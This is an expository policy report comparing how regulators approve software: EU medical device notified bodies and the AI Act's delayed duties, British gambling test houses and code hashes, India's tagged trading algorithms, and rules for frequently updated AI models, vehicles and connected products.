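EU medical device law has relied on notified bodies since the 1990s, so it offers better evidence of how they perform. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021, and its Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could cause.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs and a change in them could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

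Makers of class I software can assess it themselves, through a procedure called internal control, but a notified body must assess software in any higher class. A fertility calculator can stay in class I, while a program that reads brain scans to guide the treatment of acute stroke belongs in class III. Rule 11 classifies software mainly by how severe the harm could be, with little regard for how likely it is. Makers could approve much of this software themselves under the previous law, so Rule 11 required many of them to use an outside assessor for the first time.

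Certifying a medical device often takes more than a year. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission paid for, surveyed all 53 notified bodies for medical devices in March 2026. Among bodies that had certified both a quality system and a product, 51% usually took 13 to 18 months from signing a contract with the maker, and another 31% took 19 to 24 months. These figures cover medical devices in general, since the survey did not report software separately.

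Manufacturers describe even longer waits. In a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 54% said this stage took at least 19 months, and a third said it took more than two years. Most also needed at least six months beforehand to prepare the application, and often several more to get a contract. A manufacturer that gave the middle answer to all three questions would have spent 27 to 39 months on the process. China's review of a company's own AI model usually takes two to five months, though it doesn't involve clinical evidence.

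Neither set of figures is very reliable. The survey of notified bodies gives each body's answer equal weight, although a few large ones handle much of the certification. The bodies' trade association, Team-NB, reports in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that 33 of its 41 members had each issued fewer than 300 certificates under the new rules, while two had issued more than 1,000. In an earlier round of the survey, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 36 of the 53 bodies had no system that could produce data on how long certification takes. The manufacturers who answered were volunteers, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to take part.

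Assessment bodies and manufacturers also disagree about who causes the delays. Only 14 of 52 bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete, while 80% of manufacturers said they met the deadlines agreed with their assessor. Both statements could be true, because a company can submit an incomplete file on time.

A first certificate for a product cost manufacturers a median of €100,000, about half of which went to the notified body. Most manufacturers also need a certificate for their quality system, which cost another €50,000. The averages were almost twice as high because a few certificates cost far more, including one that cost €1.3 million. Only about 50 companies answered these questions, and the researchers warn that their method may overstate the costs.

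The regulation, as quoted by Casus Consulting (2024), requires the bodies that assess conformity to publish their standard fees. The application fee, a small part of the total, is €6,048 in BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities (EUR)* (2026) and €2,480 in TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities under the MDR* (2025). Maintaining a certificate also cost the median manufacturer €30,000 a year.

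Some products don't sell enough to cover this cost. Of the 152 device manufacturers in the survey, 73 had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said that the revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again, and only one mentioned a recall or a safety concern. Some of the devices may never have had sound evidence behind them, and a stricter law is supposed to remove those. But a cost that barely depends on sales falls hardest on products for rare conditions and on small companies.

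### Private assessors and waves of demand

Legal deadlines cause part of the shortage by bunching applications together. Makers of older devices generally had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 to keep selling while they waited. Notified bodies received nearly 5,800 applications in the four months to the end of June 2024. The running total rose by only about 3,300 in the year to February 2026, though this figure is approximate because some bodies changed how they count applications.

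Private assessors adjust their staff to the work available. Team-NB reported that its members' staff shrank in 2025 for the first time in more than ten years, with 8% fewer in-house assessors and 21% fewer contractors. The Austrian figures, which cover every assessment body, show a milder change, with 4% more in-house assessors in the second half of 2025 and a fall only in contractors. A ministry could keep experts on its payroll until demand rises again, but a company that earns its money from assessments has less reason to do so.

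The EU has responded to the shortage mainly by giving manufacturers more time. In 2023 it extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, because the bodies could not complete the assessments in time. This kept useful products on the market, but it also rewarded manufacturers that had put off their applications and let devices not yet assessed under the new rules stay on sale for years.

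In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform. Certificates currently last at most five years. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the proposal would drop this general limit and have notified bodies review certificates periodically instead. EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules* reports that the proposal would also set time limits for assessments and give the European Medicines Agency a larger role. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would also put certain devices in lower risk classes and create a special route for breakthrough products.

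The Commission puts the savings at €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). Many device users also want changes. EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, supports the regulation but calls software certification "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive". The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

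Dropping the five-year limit would probably help most, since it would free assessors from repeating work on products that have caused no trouble. But periodic reviews could become a formality, whereas an expiry date forces someone to look at the whole file again. Deadlines alone will help less, because a body with too few experts can meet them only by turning customers away or checking less.

### The AI Act

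The AI Act uses the same conformity assessment system but rarely requires an outside assessor. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit, the maker assesses its own compliance, a procedure called internal control. The maker must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it, and then sign a declaration that the product complies.

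The main exception on the list is biometrics, which includes recognising people's faces and inferring their emotions. The maker of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, much as in class I of the Cyber Resilience Act. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the system is for police or immigration authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

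AI inside a regulated product goes through the conformity assessment for that product. Software used in stroke care, for example, goes to a notified body for medical devices, which is supposed to check the AI requirements during the same assessment. This avoids a second certificate, but it means that notified bodies with long queues also have to learn to assess machine learning.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not undergo conformity assessment or carry a CE mark. Their developers must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model counts as posing systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of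 practice from July 2025 spells out these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, but they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

The Commission notes, in the same minutes that describe the search for assessors, that new AI models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities well enough to cause serious concern. From December 2027 a company will need outside assessment to sell a firewall, but it can rely on its own tests to release a model that is good at breaking through firewalls. The Commission's powers to investigate and restrict a model help only once it knows that something is wrong.

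This difference has a practical reason. A notified body certifies a product against requirements that engineers know how to check, but no harmonised standard yet defines an acceptable risk for a general-purpose model. An assessor who had to certify a model today would largely be giving a personal opinion. Outside experts could still examine a model and report what they found, which is less demanding than declaring it compliant.

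### The delay of 2026

Unfinished standards were also the main reason the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which had been due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Companies could still legally have used internal control for most of those uses, since it doesn't depend on a standard. But each company would have had to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and then defend its interpretation to an authority that had no benchmark either.

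Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, set the new dates of December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

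The Commission had proposed more flexible timing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than the fixed dates now in the law. The Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the link to standards and kept only the fixed dates.

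The Commission's version could have brought the duties into force sooner if the standards were ready early. But it would have given drafters a reason to work slowly, since many of them work for companies that the duties will bind, and late standards would have delayed the duties until the final dates. Fixed dates remove that incentive and let companies plan. Under either design, if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU would again have to choose between enforcing vague requirements and postponing them.

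The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a maker lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2028 that has never undergone the Act's assessment. This exemption is probably less useful for software than for machines, because few software companies can keep a design unchanged for long.

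The regulation gave machinery makers a different kind of relief. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly, and it requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices may be treated similarly. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* shows that the device reform would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

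### When the maker pays the assessor

Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so a body known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. A body that certifies a bad product may lose its reputation or designation, but only if somebody finds out.

The best-known failure involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which held a full quality assurance certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. The implants ruptured unusually often, and around 300,000 women had received them before French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

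TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a patient's case, TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants inspected. Purchase records could have revealed the fraud, since PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

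The court held that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or look at business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that something might be wrong. German judges then rejected the patient's claim, but French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

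The PIP case is weaker evidence against having manufacturers pay their own auditors than people often assume. PIP's founder went to prison for deliberate fraud, and auditors who announced their visits and read only the official file would probably have missed it no matter who paid them. But a comparison with the United States suggests that payment may matter. The Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter listing at least eleven departures from good manufacturing practice. That inspection concerned saline implants and did not uncover the industrial silicone either, but the FDA, which did not depend on PIP for business, found serious problems at a company that TÜV Rheinland went on certifying.

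A 2012 investigation gave more direct evidence that some notified bodies competed on leniency. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant, based on a type that surgeons had stopped using because it harmed patients. They approached several notified bodies and found one willing to certify it.

### The safeguards and their limits

After the PIP scandal, the Commission recommended surprise visits in 2013, and the 2017 medical device regulation made them compulsory. A notified body must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. Experts from other member states and the Commission help vet the notified bodies. A notified body may not link its assessors' pay to assessment results, and it must rotate its lead auditors. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same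 assessment, and it must tell a new one about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application.

These rules deal well with the methods that failed at PIP. They have also had some effect, since unsatisfactory surprise audits are among the reasons listed for Team-NB's members withdrawing 1,090 certificates in 2025. The list doesn't show how many were withdrawn for that reason, and it includes many ordinary reasons, such as a company closing or changing assessor.

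Surprise visits are less useful for software, because there are no physical materials, such as the wrong silicone, to find. An auditor would have to check that the program customers use is the version in the file, and could do this without a visit by opening an ordinary account or buying the product in a shop.

By February 2026, notified bodies had refused only 989 of the 31,902 applications they had received under the device regulation, or about 3%. The most common recorded reasons were that the product was outside the body's field or that the file was incomplete. The low refusal rate could mean that the bodies are lenient, that weak applicants withdraw, or that assessors send questions until the maker has fixed the problem, as Chinese officials do with chatbots. It is not possible to tell which from these figures, because nobody routinely gives the same product to a second assessor.

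The manufacturer still chooses and pays its assessor. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo and three other economists reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the company being checked does neither. Factories in Gujarat normally had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. The researchers randomly chose half of 473 factories for a different system. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

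The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the assessors and how much from the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the safety of medical software. Still, the study suggests that a regulator can use private assessors without letting companies choose them, which the EU has not tried for medical devices.

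The safeguards have made the capacity problem worse. Team-NB counted only 18 designated bodies at the end of 2020, compared with about 80 under the old rules, partly because the new vetting was slow and some organisations did not attempt it. While these bodies are scarce, they have little need to please manufacturers, because a manufacturer that dislikes a strict body will struggle to find another with free capacity. As governments designate more bodies to shorten the queues, manufacturers will again be able to look for a more lenient one.

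## Approving an exact version: gambling and trading software

A notified body that certifies medical software may later have trouble telling whether hospitals are running the program it examined. Gambling regulators avoid much of this problem because the tester records a digital fingerprint of the exact files it tested, and anyone with access to the servers can check the installed files against it. Since 2025, India has applied a looser version of this idea to trading programs, using a label on every order instead of a fingerprint of the code.

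### Who may handle gambling software in Britain

According to Chambers and Partners' *What is gambling software?*, it is a criminal offence in Great Britain to make, supply, install or adapt software for online gambling without a licence from the Gambling Commission. Under the licence condition in the Gambling Commission's *Gambling software*, online casinos, bingo sites and bookmakers may use only software whose maker and supplier both hold licences. A casino therefore cannot buy an unlicensed studio's game through a licensed middleman.

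The software licence does not cover running the game for players. Spribe, an Estonian supplier, held a software licence but hosted games on its own servers, which requires a separate licence. The Gambling Commission suspended Spribe's software licence for five months from October 2025, then gave the company a warning (Gambling Commission, *Spribe OÜ*, 2026). Spribe blamed an oversight in its original application. The distinction matters because whoever runs the server can change the program, so the regulator needs to know who that is.

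### What a test house checks

Each new game also needs a report from a test house, an independent laboratory on the Gambling Commission's approved list. Under the Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021), a company may release a game once it has passed and the Commission has the report, without waiting for a reply. In practice, then, the test house clears the game. The company chooses its test house, much as an EU manufacturer chooses its notified body.

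The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021) require results to be "acceptably random", meaning that accepted statistical tests can show with high confidence that they are random. A game may not lower a player's chances after a big payout, or replace an ordinary loss with one that looks like a near miss. The company must take a game offline to change its odds.

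Testers start with the random number generator, the component that produces unpredictable numbers. They read its documentation and source code, look for publicly known weaknesses and run statistical tests on its output. They also test the numbers after the game has converted them into cards or symbols, because the conversion can introduce bias even when the generator is sound. Suppose a generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 255, all equally likely, and a card game divides each by 52 and uses the remainder to pick a card. Since 256 is four times 52 plus 48, five numbers lead to each of the first 48 cards but only four lead to each of the last four. Each of the first 48 cards is then 25% more likely to come up than each of the last four.

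Next, the testers check the rules and the return to player (RTP), the share of stakes that a game pays back over the long run. A simple game with three reels of 20 symbols has 20<sup>3</sup>, or 8,000, equally likely results. If only one of them wins, and it pays 7,600 times the stake, the RTP is:

7,600 ÷ 8,000 = 95%

The testers then make the software play itself many times to see whether it really pays back 95%. The number of spins they need depends on how much the payouts vary. To be 95% confident of measuring the RTP to within one percentage point, they need roughly:

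(1.96 × σ ÷ 0.01)<sup>2</sup> spins

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payout from one spin, measured in stakes. For the jackpot game it is about 85, so the test needs about 280 million spins. A game that pays 1.9 times the stake on half its spins has the same RTP, but its σ is only 0.95, so about 35,000 spins are enough. At 100,000 spins a second, testing even the jackpot game takes less than an hour, and nobody has to judge the results one by one, as people do with a chatbot's answers.

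Testers also trigger rare events such as jackpots deliberately, and they play the game by hand.

### The fingerprint

The test report must include the game's software number and its "digital signature". The Commission doesn't prescribe how to produce the signature, but test houses usually supply a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from every bit of a file. One common formula, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, whatever the file's size. If a programmer changes a single bit of the file, about half the bits of the hash change. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident.

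The test house calculates the hash of the files it tested and puts it in the report. Later, an inspector uses the same formula to calculate the hash of the files on the operator's server. If the two hashes match, the server holds the tested version.

Small mistakes in installing software can be very expensive. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital put new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The old code on the eighth sent many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Comparing hashes of the code on each server before the market opened would have shown that one server was different.

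A hash helps only if someone calculates it on the files actually in use. Players can't do this because the part of the game that decides who wins runs on a remote server. The Commission's list of minimum tasks for the yearly audit does not explicitly include comparing hashes on live servers, though auditors must confirm which games are on offer.

### Which updates need a new test

A new costume for a character can change a game's hash as completely as new odds. The hash shows that something has changed, so people have to decide whether the change matters. The Commission requires outside retesting of any update that may affect fairness, which it calls a major update. Other updates are minor, and the company can release them after its own tests. The Commission gives these examples:

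| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging lists of symbols to make the game run faster | Major | The code that carries out the rules has changed, though the rules have not |
| Correcting the payout in a rare bonus round | Major | The original code applied the rules wrongly |
| Changing the sound format for a new version of the iPhone's software | Minor | Only the sound files have changed |
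| Changing the colour of a character's hat because image rights are expiring | Minor | Only the artwork has changed |

The test house examines the part that changed and issues an updated report with new signatures. An update to a shared server or random number generator could affect hundreds of games, so the company and the test house choose a representative sample to retest.

The company classifies its own updates in consultation with the test house, and it has an obvious reason to call a change minor. The Gambling Commission therefore requires a yearly audit, in which an approved test house checks a random sample of both kinds of update. The auditors also check how the company controls changes and monitors its games. They must report the problems they find even if the company has already fixed them. The Commission staggers the audits over four deadlines a year to avoid overloading the test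 houses. Staggered deadlines might also have prevented some of the rush that Europe's medical assessors faced in 2024.

Between audits, companies must compare what each game pays out with its advertised RTP. The Commission suggests calculating this daily over the previous 30 days of play, and warns against combining too much data. If a fault cut the RTP from 95% to 85% on phones, and phones accounted for a tenth of the stakes, the overall figure would fall only to 94%. The Commission also tells companies not to answer complaints just by pointing to a passed test, because "errors can evade testing".

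### The stopwatch case

Since October 2021, British rules have required at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one online spin and the next, because research has linked faster play to greater risk for players. In May 2025 Stakelogic, a Dutch supplier, found that its game *Tiger Temple 88* allowed a new spin after 1.97 seconds. The company left the game online for two days until it had a fix.

After the Commission asked for more information, Stakelogic retested every game it offered in Britain and found another 15 that were too fast, according to the Gambling Commission's *Stakelogic BV Public Statement* (2026). The largest shortfall was 0.675 seconds, but many were 0.042 seconds or less. Stakelogic's staff had timed the spins with a hand-held stopwatch, which cannot reliably measure such small differences. The company took all its games off the British market while it dealt with the problem.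 In June 2026 it agreed to pay £122,835 and contribute to the cost of the investigation.

Comparing hashes would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the version that Stakelogic had meant to release. An outside test house might also have missed it, because the testing strategy requires test houses to check mainly whether games are fair and leaves the speed of play to the supplier. The standard was very clear, and a few lines of code could have measured the interval precisely, but for four years nobody outside the company seems to have checked.

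### India's registered trading programs

An algorithmic trading program automatically sends orders to buy or sell shares when certain conditions are met. In India, small investors increasingly use such programs through their brokers. In February 2025 the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out rules for these programs in a circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*.

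A broker needs the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and for any later change to it. The exchange issues an identifier for the algorithm, and every order the algorithm places must include it. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to block orders with that identifier without cutting off the broker's other customers.

Unlike a hash, a tag is not calculated from the code, so a provider could alter its program and keep using the same tag. Other rules have to make this harder. The National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that providers' algorithms must run on the broker's own servers. SEBI doesn't regulate the providers directly, but they must join an exchange's approved list, and the broker is responsible for them as its agents.

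SEBI distinguishes between "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic the provider keeps from users. An instruction to buy 100 shares whenever the price drops below 500 rupees is a white box. Exchanges can register some white box algorithms on a fast track. The provider of a black box must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again as new if its logic changes. The provider must confirm to the exchange that the report exists, but the circular does not require it to hand the report over. SEBI therefore relies more on the qualifications and records of the people behind the programs that are hardest to examine.

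Permission from an exchange does not mean that a strategy will make money. A test of one algorithm also cannot show what will happen when thousands of others react to the same price at the same moment, so exchanges must monitor algorithms' orders during trading as well.

Investors who write their own programs have more freedom. They need to register a program only if it sends more than ten orders a second to an exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors, and they may share it only with close family. Orders from slower programs still carry a standard tag that marks them as automated but doesn't identify the program.

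SEBI's rules were due to start in August 2025, but brokers and providers asked for more time to change their systems. SEBI (2025) let the brokers that were ready start in October and gave the others a series of deadlines, with the rules applying to every broker from 1 April 2026.

The lighter treatment of home-made programs has since become a weak point. In November 2026 the exchange warned brokers and providers not to classify ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients who write their own code. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that brokers must get a signed statement from each such client. A broker that fails to do so may have to pay 5,000 rupees (about $55) per client, up to 100,000 rupees. The penalty reaches that limit at 20 clients, so a broker would pay no more for 2,000 missing statements than for 20.

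### Why approval of an exact version works here

A slot game only turns a stake and a random number into a payout. Its designers can calculate the correct average payout in advance, and testers can measure whether the program delivers it. A trading program may contain more complicated logic, but it can affect the market only by sending orders, all of which pass through the exchange.

Trading has no equivalent of the RTP for judging whether a strategy is good, so India relies less on testing beforehand and more on its record of tagged orders and its power to stop them. British gambling companies also keep complete records of stakes and payouts, which can reveal faults that the test house missed. Without such records, a regulator would learn about many faults only from complaints.

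Both systems also need a licensed company that controls the running copy and has a business to lose. In 2024 the Commission found five games made by Evolution, a large licensed supplier, on six websites run by two operators without a British licence. The games were genuine, but outside the licensed system nobody had to monitor their payouts or submit to audits. Evolution blocked British access to the games and later paid £4.75 million over weak controls on its customers, according to CMS's *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round*.

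### Could a regulator approve an exact AI model?

Identifying the model would be easier than confirming that customers were using it. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, at two bytes per parameter, takes up about 810 gigabytes. A computer that processes one gigabyte a second could calculate its hash in under 15 minutes. Like a gambling inspector, the regulator would need access to the servers to confirm that the same file was answering customers' questions.

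The hash of a model's weights stays the same if the developer changes only the hidden instructions, even if the chatbot then behaves quite differently. If the developer compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes even if users notice no difference. A regulator could also record hashes of the instructions and filters, but not of the web pages and emails that an AI agent will read next month, any of which might change what the agent does.

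Even if the regulator could freeze every file, it would still need a specification to test the model against. A slot game's pay table sets the correct payout for every result, but nobody has written anything comparable for safe conversation. If someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, the same accurate answer could help a worried parent or a poisoner. A pass mark on a bank of questions, like China's, does not define safe behaviour. A regulator could therefore prove that a company was running the approved model without knowing whether that model was safe.

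A defender of exact-version approval could reply that a regulator doesn't have to specify everything. Some narrower properties of an AI service are as easy to state as the 2.5-second rule. For example, a shopping agent could have a spending limit of £100 a day unless its user confirms a larger amount. The developer can enforce that limit in the payment software, outside the model, so that it applies whatever the model does. A test house could read this code, try to bypass it and record its hash, and the payment log would later show whether the limit had held. Similar rules could restrict which websites an agent may use, or require it to stop within a second of a shutdown command.

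This reply is right about such limits, but they need careful drafting. A limit of £100 per purchase, for instance, would still allow an agent to make fifty purchases of £99. SEBI is considering controls of this general kind for AI in financial markets. IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026) reports that SEBI's chairman said in October 2026 that the planned guidelines would include kill switches and human oversight. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that the regulator was still preparing them in late November.

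Such limits work best when an AI system acts through a few channels that ordinary software can control, like payments. They offer much less protection against a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, because the harm comes from the text, and a chatbot has to send text to its users.

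## Approval when the software keeps changing

An online slot game can go months between updates that need retesting. AI companies replace their models much faster. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A regulator that had to approve every version would often receive the next one before it had finished reviewing the last.

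Four releases in seven weeks have three gaps between them, which average 2⅓ weeks. Suppose a review takes 13 weeks, which is within the usual range for Chinese chatbots. The number of new models that arrive during one review is then:

13 ÷ 2⅓ ≈ 5.6

By the time the regulator cleared the first model, five more would be waiting and a sixth would be about a week away. Even this assumes the regulator starts on each model as soon as it arrives, which would take about six teams. A single team could clear only four models a year, while the company would submit about 22. After a year about 18 would be waiting, which would take the team four and a half years to clear.

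The company would skip versions and submit perhaps every sixth one. The public would get fewer but larger upgrades, and a fix for a dangerous fault would have to wait for approval unless the regulator made an exception. Some new models are cheaper variants that don't replace existing ones, but each would still need approval.

Regulators of AI, vehicles and medical devices have avoided such queues by allowing most updates without review. The table compares four ways of doing this.

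| System | What the first clearance covers | When an update needs a new one | What identifies the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI filing | A public AI service | No clear rule for new versions | Often just the name of the model family |
| EU conformity assessment | A product and its intended purpose | After a substantial modification | The maker's technical file |
| UN Regulation 156 | A type of vehicle and the maker's process for updating it | If it affects a feature under type approval | A number for the approved software |
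| Medical change plan | A device and a list of future changes | If it falls outside the plan | The maker's records |

In all four, the company makes the first judgement about whether an update matters.

### China: one entry for a family of models

China's 2022 filing rules, which also apply to generative AI, give providers ten working days after a change to report it, so the public may be using the new version before it is reported. The regulator then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing, according to the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

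Companies must report changes to the information on file, rather than changes to the model itself. If a new version keeps its name, purpose and general design, most of the answers on the form may still be correct. Guangzhou's official filing guide lists six steps for a first filing and mentions the duty to report changes, but it has no steps for a new version of a model.

China's national standard on generative AI also requires companies to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates. Companies do this in-house and decide for themselves which updates are important, and the clause does not require them to send officials the result. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

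The public register shows that few model updates lead to new filings. In 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released at least ten versions of their models, but Qian found that the register of generative AI services listed them under three names: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Officials had intended the separate algorithm register to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one of those entries, although they differ greatly in ability. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3 in step-by-step reasoning. In the company's own tests, V3 solved 39% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition and R1 solved 80%. By DeepSeek's figures, the further training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to train V3.

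A company can also end up running a new model without doing anything. CloudBase, a Tencent service for app developers, planned to withdraw a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model on 27 September 2026 and advised customers to move to a version named 0731, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model*. CloudBase's *Deprecated Models List* gave 0731 an end date of 2 November, 36 days later, after which the system would automatically switch remaining customers to V4.1. CloudBase warns that automatic switching can cause unexpected differences in behaviour. An app maker that registered its use of a filed model could therefore be offering the public a different one.

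The CAC may know more than the register shows. Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in contact with AI companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. This could alert them to a major new version, but outsiders can't tell how often it leads to another test. A company that fails to report a change first gets a warning and an order to correct it. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which would hardly deter a large developer.

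### The EU: substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". As Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, this is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. The maker need not retest parts that the change does not affect. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the maker's duties.

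Schnurr's paper, written for CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, uses hiring software as an example. A retailer buys a program that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then starts using the program to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video interviews. If none of this was foreseen in the original assessment, the changes are very probably a substantial modification.

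Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the program every year on the latest applications, which could make it slightly less accurate for some groups. The retailer might also lower the score applicants need for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provides. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer one. Whether any of these changes counts depends partly on how broadly the vendor described future changes at the start, so vendors have good reason to describe them very broadly. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

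The Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar test. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects authorities and notified bodies to follow it. Most updates are not substantial modifications, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, though even a security update can be one. The March draft of the guidance told makers to ask whether an update opens a new way to attack the product, or makes a known attack more likely or more damaging. Adding a menu language normally would not, but adding remote access to a product that previously worked only inside the home probably would.

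Exempting most security fixes is sensible, because a maker that had to pay for an assessment every time it fixed a vulnerability would fix fewer of them. Software companies had pressed for this exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes it in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. But the same test gives makers of older products a reason to play down their upgrades. OSADL (2026), an association for open-source software in industry, notes that products sold before 11 December 2027 come under the Act's main rules only if someone substantially modifies them later.

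Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a program is 95% accurate when its maker assesses it, and each monthly update lowers its accuracy by a fifth of a percentage point, too little to notice. After two years its accuracy will be about 90%. The maker is legally supposed to compare each version with the original assessment, but a maker that tests each version only against the previous one could miss the decline.

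Authorities will normally learn about an update only if the maker decides that it needs a new outside assessment, or if something goes wrong. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had 24 hours to give a first warning of a serious security incident or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting. Neither law's main duties apply yet, so there is no evidence on how well makers classify their own updates.

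### Vehicles: certifying the update process

Modern cars receive software updates over the air, and some of these alter safety features such as steering or braking. Under UN Regulation 156, which countries adopted in 2020, authorities examine how the manufacturer handles updates in general. The regulation has applied in the EU to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

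The procedure has four stages:

1. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits the maker's system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years.
2. Before each update, the maker identifies which vehicles will receive it, checks that it works with their other systems, and records whether it affects anything under type approval.
3. If the update does affect an approved feature, the maker asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise the maker can release the update without asking.
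4. The maker keeps an identification number for the software behind each approved feature. An inspector can usually read the numbers through the car's diagnostic socket and compare them with the approval.

A carmaker can release an update to the music player at once, but may need the approval authority's consent to change automatic steering. The authority sees the maker's procedures and any updates the maker refers to it, and can ask for records of the rest. The software's identification number has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number can run different code if the maker judged that the difference did not affect the approval.

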